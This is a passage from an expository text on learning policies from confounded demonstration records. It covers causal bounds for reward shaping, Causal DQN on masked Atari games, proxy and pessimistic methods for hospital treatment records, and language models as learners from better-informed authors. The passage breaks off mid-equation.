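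The optimistic equation is therefore unsuitable for choosing actions directly. It suits a learner that can still practise, because practice corrects estimates that are too high. An estimate that is too low is more harmful during practice, since the learner may never try the action and so never correct the estimate.

Records from several demonstrators can lower the upper limit for a state, because each demonstrator's records give a valid limit and the lowest of these is also valid. The practical algorithm also skips any action that never occurs in a state, since the equation would assign it the highest possible value. Skipping these actions makes the limits more informative but weakens the guarantee, because an untried action might have been the best one.

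### A robot that learns to keep its balance

Li and colleagues use the limits for reward shaping, which gives a learner extra rewards for progress before the real ones arrive. They choose a number $\phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and add $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel except for the first and last potentials. The last is zero, so their total depends only on where the agent started and can't change which policy is best. Bad potentials can still slow learning.

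True optimal values make good potentials, and a naive learner would estimate them from the records. A robot that crosses a hallway with small or big steps shows how this goes wrong. When the robot is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, while a big step leaves it in place and makes it unstable. When it is unstable, a hidden coin toss determines which step size will work. The right size moves it forward, makes it stable again and earns a point, while the wrong size loses a point and leaves it unstable. A robot that can't see the coin should take small steps to stay stable.

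| Source of the values at the start of the hallway | Unstable | Stable | Extra reward for regaining balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values for a robot that can't see the coin | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Naive estimate, competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Naive estimate, incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal upper limit | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The competent demonstrator sees the coin and always takes the right step, so losing its balance does not reduce its reward. A learner that uses this demonstrator's values as potentials therefore gets no extra reward for staying stable. The incompetent demonstrator always takes the wrong step when unstable, and a learner that uses its values receives a large penalty for regaining balance.

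Confounding is probably not the only reason for that last result. Under the stated rules, the incompetent demonstrator loses a point on every step once it is unstable, so a stable start can't actually be worse. But the robot is stable only early in an episode, when most of the losses are still to come, while its unstable steps continue to the end, when few losses remain. Averaging over all visits to a state would therefore make stability look worse even without confounding.

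The incompetent demonstrator's records still provide the tighter upper limit on the reward, because a learner needs records of failure to lower an optimistic limit. When the robot is unstable, each demonstrator takes a small step half the time. The competent one always earns a point for it, so the upper limit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The incompetent one always loses a point, so the limit is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which is the true average.

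The published example isn't quite consistent in two places. An appendix gives the causal limits as 7.6 and 9.3 instead of 9.0 and 9.5, though both pairs favour stability. The true values of 5.0 and 5.5 imply that a small step from a stable position earns half a point, except at the goal, but the printed rule gives a full point. Under that rule, the true values would be 9 and 10, and the causal limit for a stable robot would be too low.

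### Results on the windy boards

The learner in the main experiments was a modified version of Q-UCB, a method that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. Li and colleagues prove a limit on its regret that is proportional to

$$\sum_{(s,x) \in \text{Sub}} \frac{H^5 \log(SAT)}{\Delta(s,x)} \;+\; \sum_{(s,x) \notin \text{Sub}} \frac{H^6 \log(SAT)}{\Delta(s,x)}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\Delta(s,x)$ is how much worse action $x$ is than the best one. The set Sub contains the actions that the potentials help the learner rule out early. Without shaping, every action falls under the second sum, so in an episode of 20 steps, shaping lowers the limit for the actions in Sub by a factor of 20. The proof requires each potential to be at least the true optimal value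 and at most $H$. The limit is for the worst case, so it doesn't predict how much faster the learner will be on a particular board.

Li and colleagues compared their potentials with three naive versions, which used the lowest, highest or average value in the demonstrators' records. They also tested BCQ, a neural network method that learns only from records and chooses actions similar to the recorded ones. The table gives the share of states in which each learner learned the best action for an agent that can't observe the wind.

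| Board | Causal limits | Naive potentials | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, no lava | 76% | 72% to 74% | 79% |
| Lava, easy | 70% | 49% to 52% | 50% |
| Lava, hard | 81% | 30% to 59% | 67% |
| Lava maze with three coins | 90% | 24% to 33% | 50% |

On the open floor, the air is still 60% of the time and mistakes do little harm, so the choice of potentials hardly matters. The choice matters most in the maze, where an agent that can't feel the wind has a good chance of safely reaching only one of the three coins. Demonstrators who feel the wind can collect the other two, and naive potentials draw the learner to places where the wind is likely to push it into the lava.

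Q-UCB without shaping found the best action in almost no states, but this is weak evidence of the value of causal limits. The original method is poorly suited to these boards because it is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with very high estimates. The naive potentials are a fairer comparison, and causal limits have a large advantage over them on the lava boards, although the learning curves average only three runs.

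On the easy and hard lava boards, one of the three demonstrators moved at random. Its moves did not depend on the wind, so its records contain no confounding. Anyone who could identify those records could estimate each move's effects directly from them. The causal limits are useful when nobody knows which records those are, or when every demonstrator could observe the wind.

### Assuming the worst when practice is impossible

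A learner that must act well from the start needs the opposite assumption. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the best possible outcome of an unrecorded action with the worst:

$$\underline Q(s,x) = P(x \mid s)\Big(\tilde R(s,x) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s,x,s') \max_{x'} \underline Q(s',x')\Big) + P(\neg x \mid s)\Big(a + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{x'} \underline Q(s',x')\Big).$$

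$\underline Q(s,x)$ is a lower limit on the value of taking action $x$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The smallest possible reward is $a$, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the $\Gamma$ above) is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Beside the lava, the lower limit on the immediate reward for stepping right is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.82, which is also the true average. The pessimistic assumption is correct here because the demonstrator held back only when stepping would have been fatal. For waiting, the lower limit is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.28. This is below the true reward of −0.1, but waiting still ranks correctly above stepping right.

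A video game has far too many screens for a table of values. Deep Q-Network (DQN), a well-known method for Atari games, trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the picture on the screen. After each recorded step, ordinary DQN adjusts its estimate for the action taken and leaves the others alone. Li and colleagues' version, Causal DQN, adjusts the estimates for all the actions. If the record contains action $x_i$, reward $y_i$ and next screen $s_{i+1}$, the target for each action $x$ is

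$$w_i(x) = \begin{cases} y_i + \gamma \max_{x'} \underline Q(s_{i+1}, x') & \text{if } x = x_i, \\ a + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{x'} \underline Q(s', x') & \text{if } x \ne x_i. \end{cases}$$

If the demonstrator takes an action 20% of the time in some situation, that action gets the ordinary target in 20% of the records and the pessimistic target in the rest. The network learns the average of its targets, so it arrives at the equation above without estimating $P(x \mid s)$ separately. The method can't search every possible screen for the worst one, so it samples some at random and uses the lowest estimate among them.

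### Pong without the opponent

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The demonstrator, a strong program, sees the whole screen and tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. Li and colleagues masked the opponent's side of the screen and the score before showing the recordings to the learner. Because the learner can't see that the opponent was stuck, centre shots look more effective than they are, as the worse button did in the door example.

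Causal DQN learned to track the ball and to aim for the corners, which the game's built-in opponent can't reach in time. It won by an average of 21 points, the largest margin possible, while ordinary DQN, trained on the same recordings, lost by an average of 20.8.

Li and colleagues ran the same test on twelve games, hiding different parts of the screen in each. The learners trained for one million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs.

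| Game | Demonstrator (full screen) | DQN practising on the masked game | DQN watching the demonstrator | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
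| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
| RoadRunner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal DQN averaged 1.04, and none of the other learners averaged more than 0.13. Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. In Gopher, where a farmer guards carrots against a burrowing animal, the demonstrator follows the gopher through its tunnel. With the tunnel masked, Causal DQN waits near the middle and moves only when the gopher starts to surface, which works better than the demonstrator's approach. In Boxing, where Causal DQN sees only the left half of the ring, it stays on that side and defends.

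### How much of this is due to confounding?

The experimenters added the confounding to these games themselves, in a way that makes the task easier than it looks. They used saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, to find which areas of the screen the demonstrator relied on, then masked some that a good player could do without. In Pong, for example, a player who always returns the ball can win without seeing the opponent. The tests therefore show that a learner can ignore misleading patterns when the visible part of the screen is enough to play well, but not how it performs when the hidden information is essential, as it is for the driver who needs to hear the horn.

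Ordinary DQN also has a problem here that is unrelated to confounding. A learner that only watches never tests its estimates for actions the demonstrator avoids, so an estimate that is too high can stay too high. Causal DQN lowers the estimates for rare actions, which would help even if the learner could see the whole screen. Separating the two effects would require training both methods on unmasked recordings as well, which the main comparison doesn't include.

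Like the cautious learner at the door, the pessimistic equation favours whatever the demonstrator did most often. When the demonstrator is strong, this rule will often produce much the same behaviour as copying. Some of Causal DQN's success may therefore come from staying close to a good player, and the main comparison doesn't test this because it has no learner that simply copies. Li and colleagues suggest that Causal DQN beats the demonstrator in some games because the demonstrator relies on irrelevant details that the masks remove.

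DQN did badly when practising on the masked games partly because it had too few steps. Li and colleagues report that it usually begins to improve after about three million steps, but it had only about one million in the comparison. Recordings therefore greatly reduce the practice a learner needs, though it can do without them if it practises for long enough.

The Atari games also fit the theory less well, because the proof assumes a fresh draw of the hidden variable at every step, like the wind in the grid worlds. The opponent's paddle in Pong moves gradually, so its position at one step is closely related to its position at the next. A learner with a memory could infer some of what the mask hides, and the learner's past actions could also carry information about the hidden part.

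### From buttons to joints and camera images

Atari players choose from a short list of actions, but a robot can vary the force on a joint continuously. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the optimistic equation to such tasks. One of their tests uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state is 11 numbers. The demonstrator sees all of them, but the learner can't see the angle of the thigh joint. A learner that practised without the angle or any help from the records reached less than half the performance of one that could see the angle.

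The equation weights each action by how often the demonstrator chose it, but the probability of any exact force is zero, so Juliani and colleagues make several approximations. They average over the demonstrator's actions instead of searching for the best one, which is reasonable only if the demonstrator is competent. They also replace the best state anywhere with the best state the robot could plausibly have reached from where it was. Learners using the resulting potentials did consistently better than learners with no shaping or with potentials from methods that ignore confounding. Juliani and colleagues prove that the exact equation gives an upper limit, but the proof doesn't cover the approximate version.

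*Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) does the same for the pessimistic version. Its tests partly address the complaint about artificial confounding, because they use existing robot data with no mask added to create a confounder. In such data, the demonstrator often acted on exact measurements of every object, while the learner gets only camera images, in which a block may be blurred or hidden behind the robot's arm.

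Their method trains several networks to estimate the value of an action, along with a network $D$ that judges how likely the action is to have come from the demonstrator. It then scores each action by

$$D(s,x)\,\bar Q(s,x) + (1 - D(s,x))\,\min_i Q_i(s,x),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the estimates and $\min_i Q_i$ is the lowest. The less an action resembles the demonstrator's, the more pessimistic the score. Li and colleagues use the lowest estimate in place of the worst state because searching for the worst state made the learner too cautious.

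With the adjustment, the average success rate across 25 tasks with camera images was 1.2 times that of the same method without it. When a simulated robot arm had to handle a single cube, success rose from 65% to 81%, but an older method with no adjustment for confounding reached 82%. A camera view contains less information than exact measurements, so no adjustment could be expected to fully match the demonstrator's performance.

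### Limits too wide to guide a choice

Limits that are already loose for a single step become looser over many, because the calculation treats each unrecorded case as leading to the best or worst state on the whole board. In the appendix's figures for the walking robot, the upper limit for a stable robot falls only from 9.3 at the start of the hallway to 8.6 after seven steps forward, while the true value falls from 5.5 to 2.0. The learner can use the limits to learn to keep its balance, but they contain hardly any information about how far it has got.

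A smaller $\Gamma$ gives narrower limits, but the analyst has to justify a value that the records can't confirm. Kallus and Zhou recommend using their analysis to decide where to collect more data or run a trial, not as a substitute for either.

Recording one more variable can sometimes make limits unnecessary. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, use the front-door approach from the driving examples. The extra variable $m$ might be the dose a patient actually takes when it differs from the one the doctor prescribed, provided that the hidden variable doesn't affect $m$ directly. Each record then gets the weight

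$$\frac{\sum_{a'} P(s', r \mid m, a', s)\,P(a' \mid s)}{P(s', r \mid m, a, s)},$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next state. The weight is large for results that are rarer in the records than they would be if the learner set the action. Standard learning methods can use the weighted records with little change, although estimating these probabilities becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. The method also requires positivity, so it would fail beside the lava, where the demonstrator never stepped right in the wind.

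## Treatment policies learned from doctors' records

Hospital records often leave out things that influenced the doctor's decision, whereas the Atari experimenters had to create a hidden variable by masking part of the screen. A doctor sees how a patient walks into the room, learns who will look after them at home, and guesses whether they can afford the follow-up visits. All of these can affect both the treatment and the recovery, but the chart may not record any of them.

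Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail. The doctors can tell who is frail, but nobody records it. The doctors give a strong drug to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others, and the drug helps both groups.

| | Share of treated patients | Share of untreated patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Not frail | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

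In the records, 58% of treated patients and 70% of untreated patients survive. The naive learner classifies the drug as harmful and withholds it from everybody, and 55% survive. The causal learner gives it to everybody, and 70% survive. With the doctors deciding, 64% survive, so replacing them with the naive learner would lead to nine more deaths per hundred patients.

A learner can make the same mistake with real records. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that doctors withdraw treatment from patients who are moving to comfort care, and that a learner without that context may recommend withdrawing it from other patients. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give the example of a diabetes model whose only state is a measure of blood sugar.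 Kidney function affects both patients' later health and the treatment that guidelines recommend, so leaving it out of the model can make it a hidden confounder.

### Two imperfect signals of frailty

Suppose the chart does contain two rough signals of frailty. A nurse tests each patient's grip on admission, and it is weak in 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others. A form also records whether the patient has a carer at home, which is true of 75% of frail patients and a third of the others.

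The drug still looks harmful when these signals replace frailty in the adjustment formula. Adjusting for grip alone gives survival rates of 61% with the drug and 66% without it, and adjusting for both signals gives 62% and 65%. The bias remains because, among patients with the same grip and home situation, the treated ones are still more likely to be frail.

Proxy methods, also called proximal causal inference, use the signals differently. They first split the treated patients by whether they have a carer.

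| Treated patients | Frail (not recorded) | Weak grip | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a carer | 90% | 74% | 54% |
| Without a carer | 60% | 56% | 66% |

The share of patients with a weak grip and the share who survive both change linearly with the share who are frail. They are therefore linearly related to each other, and the learner can find that line without knowing who is frail. Between the two rows, weak grip falls by 18 points and survival rises by 12, so a 6-point fall in weak grip goes with a 4-point rise in survival. In the hospital as a whole, 50% of patients have a weak grip, another 6 points lower, so survival would be 66% + 4% = 70% if everybody got the drug. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 55%, and both answers are exactly right.

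In matrix form, with $Z$ for the carer, $W$ for the grip and $U$ for frailty, the calculation is

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = P(y \mid Z, a)\; P(W \mid Z, a)^{-1}\; P(W).$$

The first factor is the row of survival rates for the two values of $Z$, the second inverts the two-by-two table of grip frequencies, and the third is the column of overall grip frequencies. For the drug, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & 0.66 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.56 \\ 0.26 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = 0.70.$$

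This works because each factor can be written in terms of frailty, $U$: $P(y \mid Z,a) = P(y \mid U,a)\,P(U \mid Z,a)$, $P(W \mid Z,a) = P(W \mid U)\,P(U \mid Z,a)$ and $P(W) = P(W \mid U)\,P(U)$. After substitution, everything cancels except $P(y \mid U,a)\,P(U)$, which is the formula for adjusting for frailty directly.

The method relies on three assumptions. First, among equally frail patients, grip must be unrelated to treatment and to having a carer, so that the link between grip and frailty is the same among the treated as in the whole hospital. Second, having a carer must not affect survival among equally frail patients who get the same treatment, so that frailty alone explains the difference in survival between the two rows. Third, the table must be invertible, which here means weak grip must be more common in one row than in the other. If that difference were 2 points instead of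 18, the slope of the line would be nine times as sensitive to errors in the survival rates. Two-valued signals would also be too coarse if there were three grades of frailty with different survival rates.

The assumption about carers could easily be false. Suppose a carer at home also raises a patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The true survival rates would then be 75% if everybody got the drug and 60% if nobody did. The proxy method would estimate them at 67% and 70%, so the learner would again withhold the drug. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns equally frail patients and the chart doesn't record frailty.

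### The previous chart entry as a proxy

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos apply the same algebra to treatment over many hours. They aim to learn a model for planning, so they must estimate how patients' conditions change and what reward each treatment brings. They show that averaging the records can't give the expected reward under a new policy, so they need proxies.

Their method uses the chart twice, with the previous entry in the role of the carer and the current entry in the role of the grip test. If $C_k$ is the chart entry at hour $k$ and $a_k$ the treatment, each hour contributes a matrix

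$$M_k = P(C_k \mid C_{k-1}, a_k)^{-1}\; P(C_k, c_{k-1} \mid C_{k-2}, a_{k-1}).$$

Multiplying these matrices replaces every term that involves the hidden context with one the learner can estimate from the records. The first hour has no previous entry, so the method assumes an extra signal is available at the start.

They tested it on a simulated intensive-care unit with four grades of severity, three intensities of treatment and a hidden risk profile, low or high, that stays the same throughout the nine-hour episode. The resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than the naive learner's, and the model predicted patients' conditions more accurately from the second hour on.

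This is weak support for the method. The model of how conditions change still averages over the doctors' informed choices, so only the reward half has any correction. The theorem also doesn't cover the paper's own example. Its proof inverts a table relating the previous chart entry to the current combination of chart entry and risk profile, but only a square table can have an inverse, and in the simulation this one has four columns and eight rows. The stated condition fails whenever the hidden context has more than one value.

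### Hidden variables that last

The previous chart entry is useful as a proxy only if the hidden context lasts. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that their condition fails if the context is redrawn independently at every step, because earlier entries then contain no information about it. Methods without proxies usually have more trouble with a lasting hidden variable than with one that is redrawn at each step.

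A hidden variable is memoryless if its value at each step depends on the current recorded state but on nothing earlier. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) work out how large the error in an estimate of a policy's value can be, with and without this property. A patient can earn up to one point a day for $H$ days, so the worst possible error is $H$. In the table, $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the hidden variable can affect the doctors' choices, with $\Gamma = 1 + \varepsilon$ in the sensitivity model from the windy grid worlds.

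| Hidden variable | Limited influence on the doctors | Unlimited influence |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn afresh at each step | Some error of order $\varepsilon H$ is unavoidable, but known methods keep it within order $\varepsilon H^2$ | Error can be of order $H$ |
| Persists | Error of standard methods can be of order $H$, even if the doctors ignored the variable | Error can be of order $H$, but the value is recoverable in a special case where the variable never changes |

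So even in the easiest case, the records don't determine a new policy's exact value. Kausik and colleagues prove this with two worlds that produce identical records but in which the same new policy's value differs by $2\varepsilon H$.

A variable can do this much damage even if the doctors ignored it, as an invented example shows. A treatment suits half of all patients and is bad for the rest, and nobody can tell which are which. Each morning the doctors toss a coin to decide whether to treat. A patient survives the day if the decision is right and has an even chance of dying if it is wrong.

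On any day, 75% of treated patients survive. Half of patients would survive ten days of continuous treatment, because the treatment suits them every day. The standard evaluation method, fitted Q-evaluation, instead gives $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, because it works backwards from the last day and assumes that the chart contains everything relevant about a patient. More data would not change this estimate. It would be correct if each patient's type were redrawn every morning.

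A hidden variable that never changes can also be inferred from a patient's record. Kausik and colleagues cluster patients by how their conditions evolve, evaluate the policy within each cluster, and average the results, weighted by cluster size. They prove that this estimate converges to the policy's true value if each patient's record is long enough, the types of patient behave differently enough, and the doctors sometimes did what the new policy would do. The idea resembles the recurrence theorem for the lunar lander, where the key setting could be inferred from each flight. In a sepsis simulator, they hid which patients had diabetes, and also hid glucose readings during clustering because those would have made the task too easy. Their method evaluated policies much more accurately than one that ignored the hidden variable. However, real intensive-care stays are often short, and a patient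 who dies on the second day leaves little data for clustering.

### Does the chart forget?

Bruns-Smith and Zhou treat frailty as memoryless only if the chart contains good, regularly updated signals of it, such as age, other illnesses, recent laboratory results and the ability to manage daily tasks. They think wealth is unlikely to be memoryless, because it persists and medical records seldom reflect it.

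They also prove that an analyst can test for memory indirectly. Under some regularity conditions, the hidden variable is memoryless exactly when the recorded state has the Markov property, meaning that the past adds nothing to predictions once the present is known. In the coin-tossing hospital, a treated patient has an 83% chance of surviving the day if the doctors also treated them the day before, and a 67% chance if not. Yesterday's treatment still helps predict today's outcome, so the hidden variable must have memory.

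One of the conditions, called faithfulness, rules out cases where two influences of the hidden variable happen to cancel in the records. A failure to detect memory may also just mean there was too little data.

If the past does help, the analyst can add earlier chart entries to the state, but each addition leaves fewer comparable patients. In the coin-tossing hospital, the coin assigns treatment ten days in a row to only one patient in 1,024. If the test finds memory and the main worry is a lasting variable such as wealth, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against their own method. They recommend recording more about patients or using a model that allows for a hidden state.

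### Pessimism and sepsis

Their method for memoryless variables gives each treatment a pessimistic score, a weighted average of its mean recorded outcome and the mean of its worst recorded outcomes. Suppose the doctors use a treatment half the time, and hidden information can at most double or halve the odds that they choose it. The score is then three quarters of the overall mean plus one quarter of the mean for the worst third of cases.

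For the drug for frail patients, this gives scores of 44% for the drug and 55% for withholding it, so the pessimistic learner makes the same mistake as the naive one. The doctors' knowledge of frailty actually changes the odds by a factor of four. With that limit, the scores fall to 36% and 44%, which are valid lower limits on survival but still favour the wrong choice. Pessimism protects a learner from relying on an estimate that is too high, but it does little to help the learner choose a good treatment whose recorded results are too low.

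The method did help in a simulation where an aggressive treatment worked in good periods and did harm in bad ones. The doctors could tell these periods apart and tended to use the treatment in good ones, so the naive learner always chose it and scored −2.34. The robust method scored −1.82 at best, or −1.57 with one earlier chart entry added. Always choosing the moderate treatment would have scored 0, so most of the loss remained.

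Bruns-Smith and Zhou then applied the method to sepsis, an extreme response to infection, using the public intensive-care database MIMIC-III. The records cover 72 hours of treatment with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The 25 possible actions are combinations of doses of the two, and the reward is 1 if the patient leaves hospital and −1 if they die. Adding one earlier chart entry, and then a second, improved predictions of the patient's next state, but a third and fourth had no detectable benefit, so they used two.

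To choose a limit on the hidden influence, they dropped each recorded variable in turn and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. The odds changed by a factor of at most 1.42 in 90% of cases and at most 2.48 in 99%. An analyst can then argue that no unrecorded variable is likely to matter more than the recorded ones. That is plausible for intensive care, where the chart includes most vital signs, but the argument fails if the most important variable was not recorded.

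As the assumed hidden influence grew, the recommended policy shifted from fluids alone towards vasopressors. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that this agrees with clinical studies of the risks of too much fluid, but say that the case study is not a medical analysis. It shows that the recommendation depends on the assumption about hidden information, but not how many patients would have lived under either version of the policy.

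### Many worlds for one set of records

A learner can also build several explanations of the same records and give less weight to actions on which they disagree. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call this disagreement delphic uncertainty, after the ambiguous oracle. It is distinct from uncertainty due to chance and, unlike uncertainty that shrinks with more data, it remains even when the data are unlimited.

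The method has three steps:

1. Train several models, each with a different kind of hidden variable, to reproduce the doctors' choices and the recorded results. Each model is a "compatible world".
2. Use each world to estimate the value of every action in every state under the policy being learned, and compute the variance of these estimates across worlds.
3. Run an ordinary learning method, but subtract a multiple of the variance from each action's value:

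$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w(s,a)\big).$$

Two worlds fit the records of the drug for frail patients. In one, there is no hidden variable, and survival is 58% with the drug and 70% without it. In the other, frailty explains the records, and survival is 70% with the drug and 55% without it. Survival differs more between the worlds when the drug is withheld (a variance of 0.0056) than when it is given (0.0036), so the penalty moves the learner in the right direction. But $\lambda$ would have to be about 60 to reverse the choice, and the records don't determine $\lambda$. The result also depends on which worlds the analyst builds. Pace and colleagues used 10 worlds for a sepsis simulator and 15 for real records, and they regard the best way to choose them as an open question.

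In the simulator, where diabetes was the hidden variable, the disagreement was greatest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects diabetes confounded. The real records covered more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. Again the treatments were fluids and vasopressors, and the goal was to avoid circulatory failure. Pace and colleagues deleted up to 14 recorded variables, including age, weight and various diagnoses, to create hidden variables that they could check against. They compared their method with copying the doctors and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an established method that lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the records.

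| Deleted from the records | Largest effect on doctors' choices | Copying the doctors | CQL | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3-fold | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29-fold | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48-fold | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200-fold | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

Higher scores are better, and the margins of error are mostly about one point. The penalty did not help when nothing important was missing. Deleting all 14 variables lowered CQL's score by 8.9 points, and the delphic method recovered 2.9 of them. Without those variables, CQL did no better than copying the doctors.

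No patient received these treatments, so the scores are estimates. Pace and colleagues put the deleted variables back and used them to calculate how each policy would have done. This fairly tests whether a method copes with a missing variable, and anyone with a rich data set can do it. It can't correct for anything the hospital never recorded, and Pace and colleagues acknowledge that the data lack important information such as patients' medical history and social circumstances. They also asked six clinicians to compare the policies' recommendations for simulated patients without knowing which method had produced them. Their rankings supported the delphic method where confounding was strong, but clinicians could judge only whether a treatment seemed sensible, without observing its effects.

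### Moving to another hospital

Even a survival estimate that is correct for one hospital may be wrong for another. Suppose that in the first hospital's records, 50% of patients with kidney disease survive on a drug, as do 90% of patients without kidney disease. If 20% of its patients have kidney disease, 82% survive overall. At a new hospital where 60% of patients have kidney disease, survival will be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66% if the drug works the same way there.

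Liao and colleagues generalise this to cases where no single source of data resembles the new population in every respect. In the simplest version, the first source shares the new population's outcomes for given patients and treatments, and the second shares its mix of patients:

$$E^*[Y \mid x, a] = E^{(2)}\Big[\,E^{(1)}[\,Y \mid x, a, W\,]\;\Big|\;x\,\Big].$$

Here $x$ is what the doctor can see, $a$ is the treatment, and $W$ is another recorded variable, such as kidney disease, that the treatment doesn't affect. The inner average comes from the first source and the outer one from the second.

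A hidden confounder biases the inner average, so Liao and colleagues replace it with a "bridge function", a function of $W$, $x$ and $a$ that reproduces the recorded outcomes on average for each value of a set of instruments. The straight line through grip and survival serves the same purpose in the frailty example. The learner then considers every bridge function that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the policy whose worst case across them is best. In the one-step version with simple function classes, the policy's expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the smallest data set. Liao and colleagues also extend the method to sequences of decisions and report that numerical experiments support the method.

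The guarantee depends on more assumptions than the single-hospital version. The instruments must be valid, the recorded signals must vary enough with the hidden variable, and somebody must know which parts of each source apply to the new population. The worst-case step allows for limited data but not for mistakes in these assumptions. For instance, if the new hospital's nurses are better at spotting side effects, the first hospital's survival rates don't apply there, and the new hospital couldn't learn this from its own outcomes until it started using the drug.

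### Records or a trial

The case for these methods is that hospitals already have the records, trials can be slow, expensive or unethical, and patients need treatment in the meantime. A learner that ignores hidden variables in effect assumes that there are none. Pace and colleagues conclude from their experiments that learners can reduce the harm from confounding even when they can't identify the hidden variable. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add that an analyst can at least see how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the recommendation.

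The objection to these methods is that each depends on an assumption about something nobody recorded. One requires that having a carer doesn't affect survival directly, another that hidden information changes the odds of treatment by no more than a given factor, and a third that the real world resembles one of 15 models. Some assumptions, such as memorylessness, have testable consequences, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou concede that nobody can rule out more complex confounders in advance. They also say that the completeness conditions behind proxy methods, which generalise the requirement that the table be invertible, can't be verified.

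A randomised trial needs none of these claims, because a coin toss assigns the treatment. In the frailty example, a trial with about 160 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 55% survival at the usual 5% significance level. A million charts without proxies would still make the drug look harmful. Liao and colleagues note that trial participants may differ in wealth, genetics or clinical condition from the patients who later get the treatment. But the trial should settle disagreements between methods about whether the drug works in the people who took part, and a policy that departs sharply from what doctors do now should be supported by one.

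Records can still make a trial shorter or less harmful. Bruns-Smith and Zhou simulated a learner that could experiment over 250 four-step episodes. When it used confounded records only to set upper limits on what each action could achieve, it lost less than half as much reward through poor choices as a learner with no records. When it treated the same records as its own experiments, it lost more than ten times as much as the learner with no records, because it began with a strong but wrong estimate of which action was best and needed much more data to correct it.

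## Language models trained on the words and results of people who knew more

Authors usually know things they don't put on the page. A restaurant reviewer has eaten the meal, and a programmer knows how much memory the machine has. A language model learns by predicting the next word of such text, so the authors are its demonstrators and their words are the actions. The model is in much the same position as a learner with hospital charts that omit what the doctor saw.

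Language models can misjudge the effect of a change when the people behind their training text knew things the text leaves out. *The Challenge Of Using LLMs To Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) examines language models that simulate shoppers in pricing experiments. A real experimenter changes only the price, but in ordinary text a seller chose the price knowing something about the product and its buyers, so a higher price in the prompt may also suggest a better product or a keener customer. Using a real experiment on 40 products as a benchmark, the paper found that changing the price systematically shifted things that the prompt left unspecified and that should have stayed constant.

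### When the model continues its own text

A conversation with a chatbot mixes words from two sources. Ortega and colleagues reduce this to four words. A person supplies the first, the model the second and the person the third, and the model then has to predict the fourth. Let $\theta$ be whatever the authors of the training text knew and the model doesn't. If people had written all three words, the right belief about $\theta$ would be

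$$P(\theta \mid x_1, x_2, x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2).$$

But the model wrote $x_2$ without knowing $\theta$, so the factor for that word should go:

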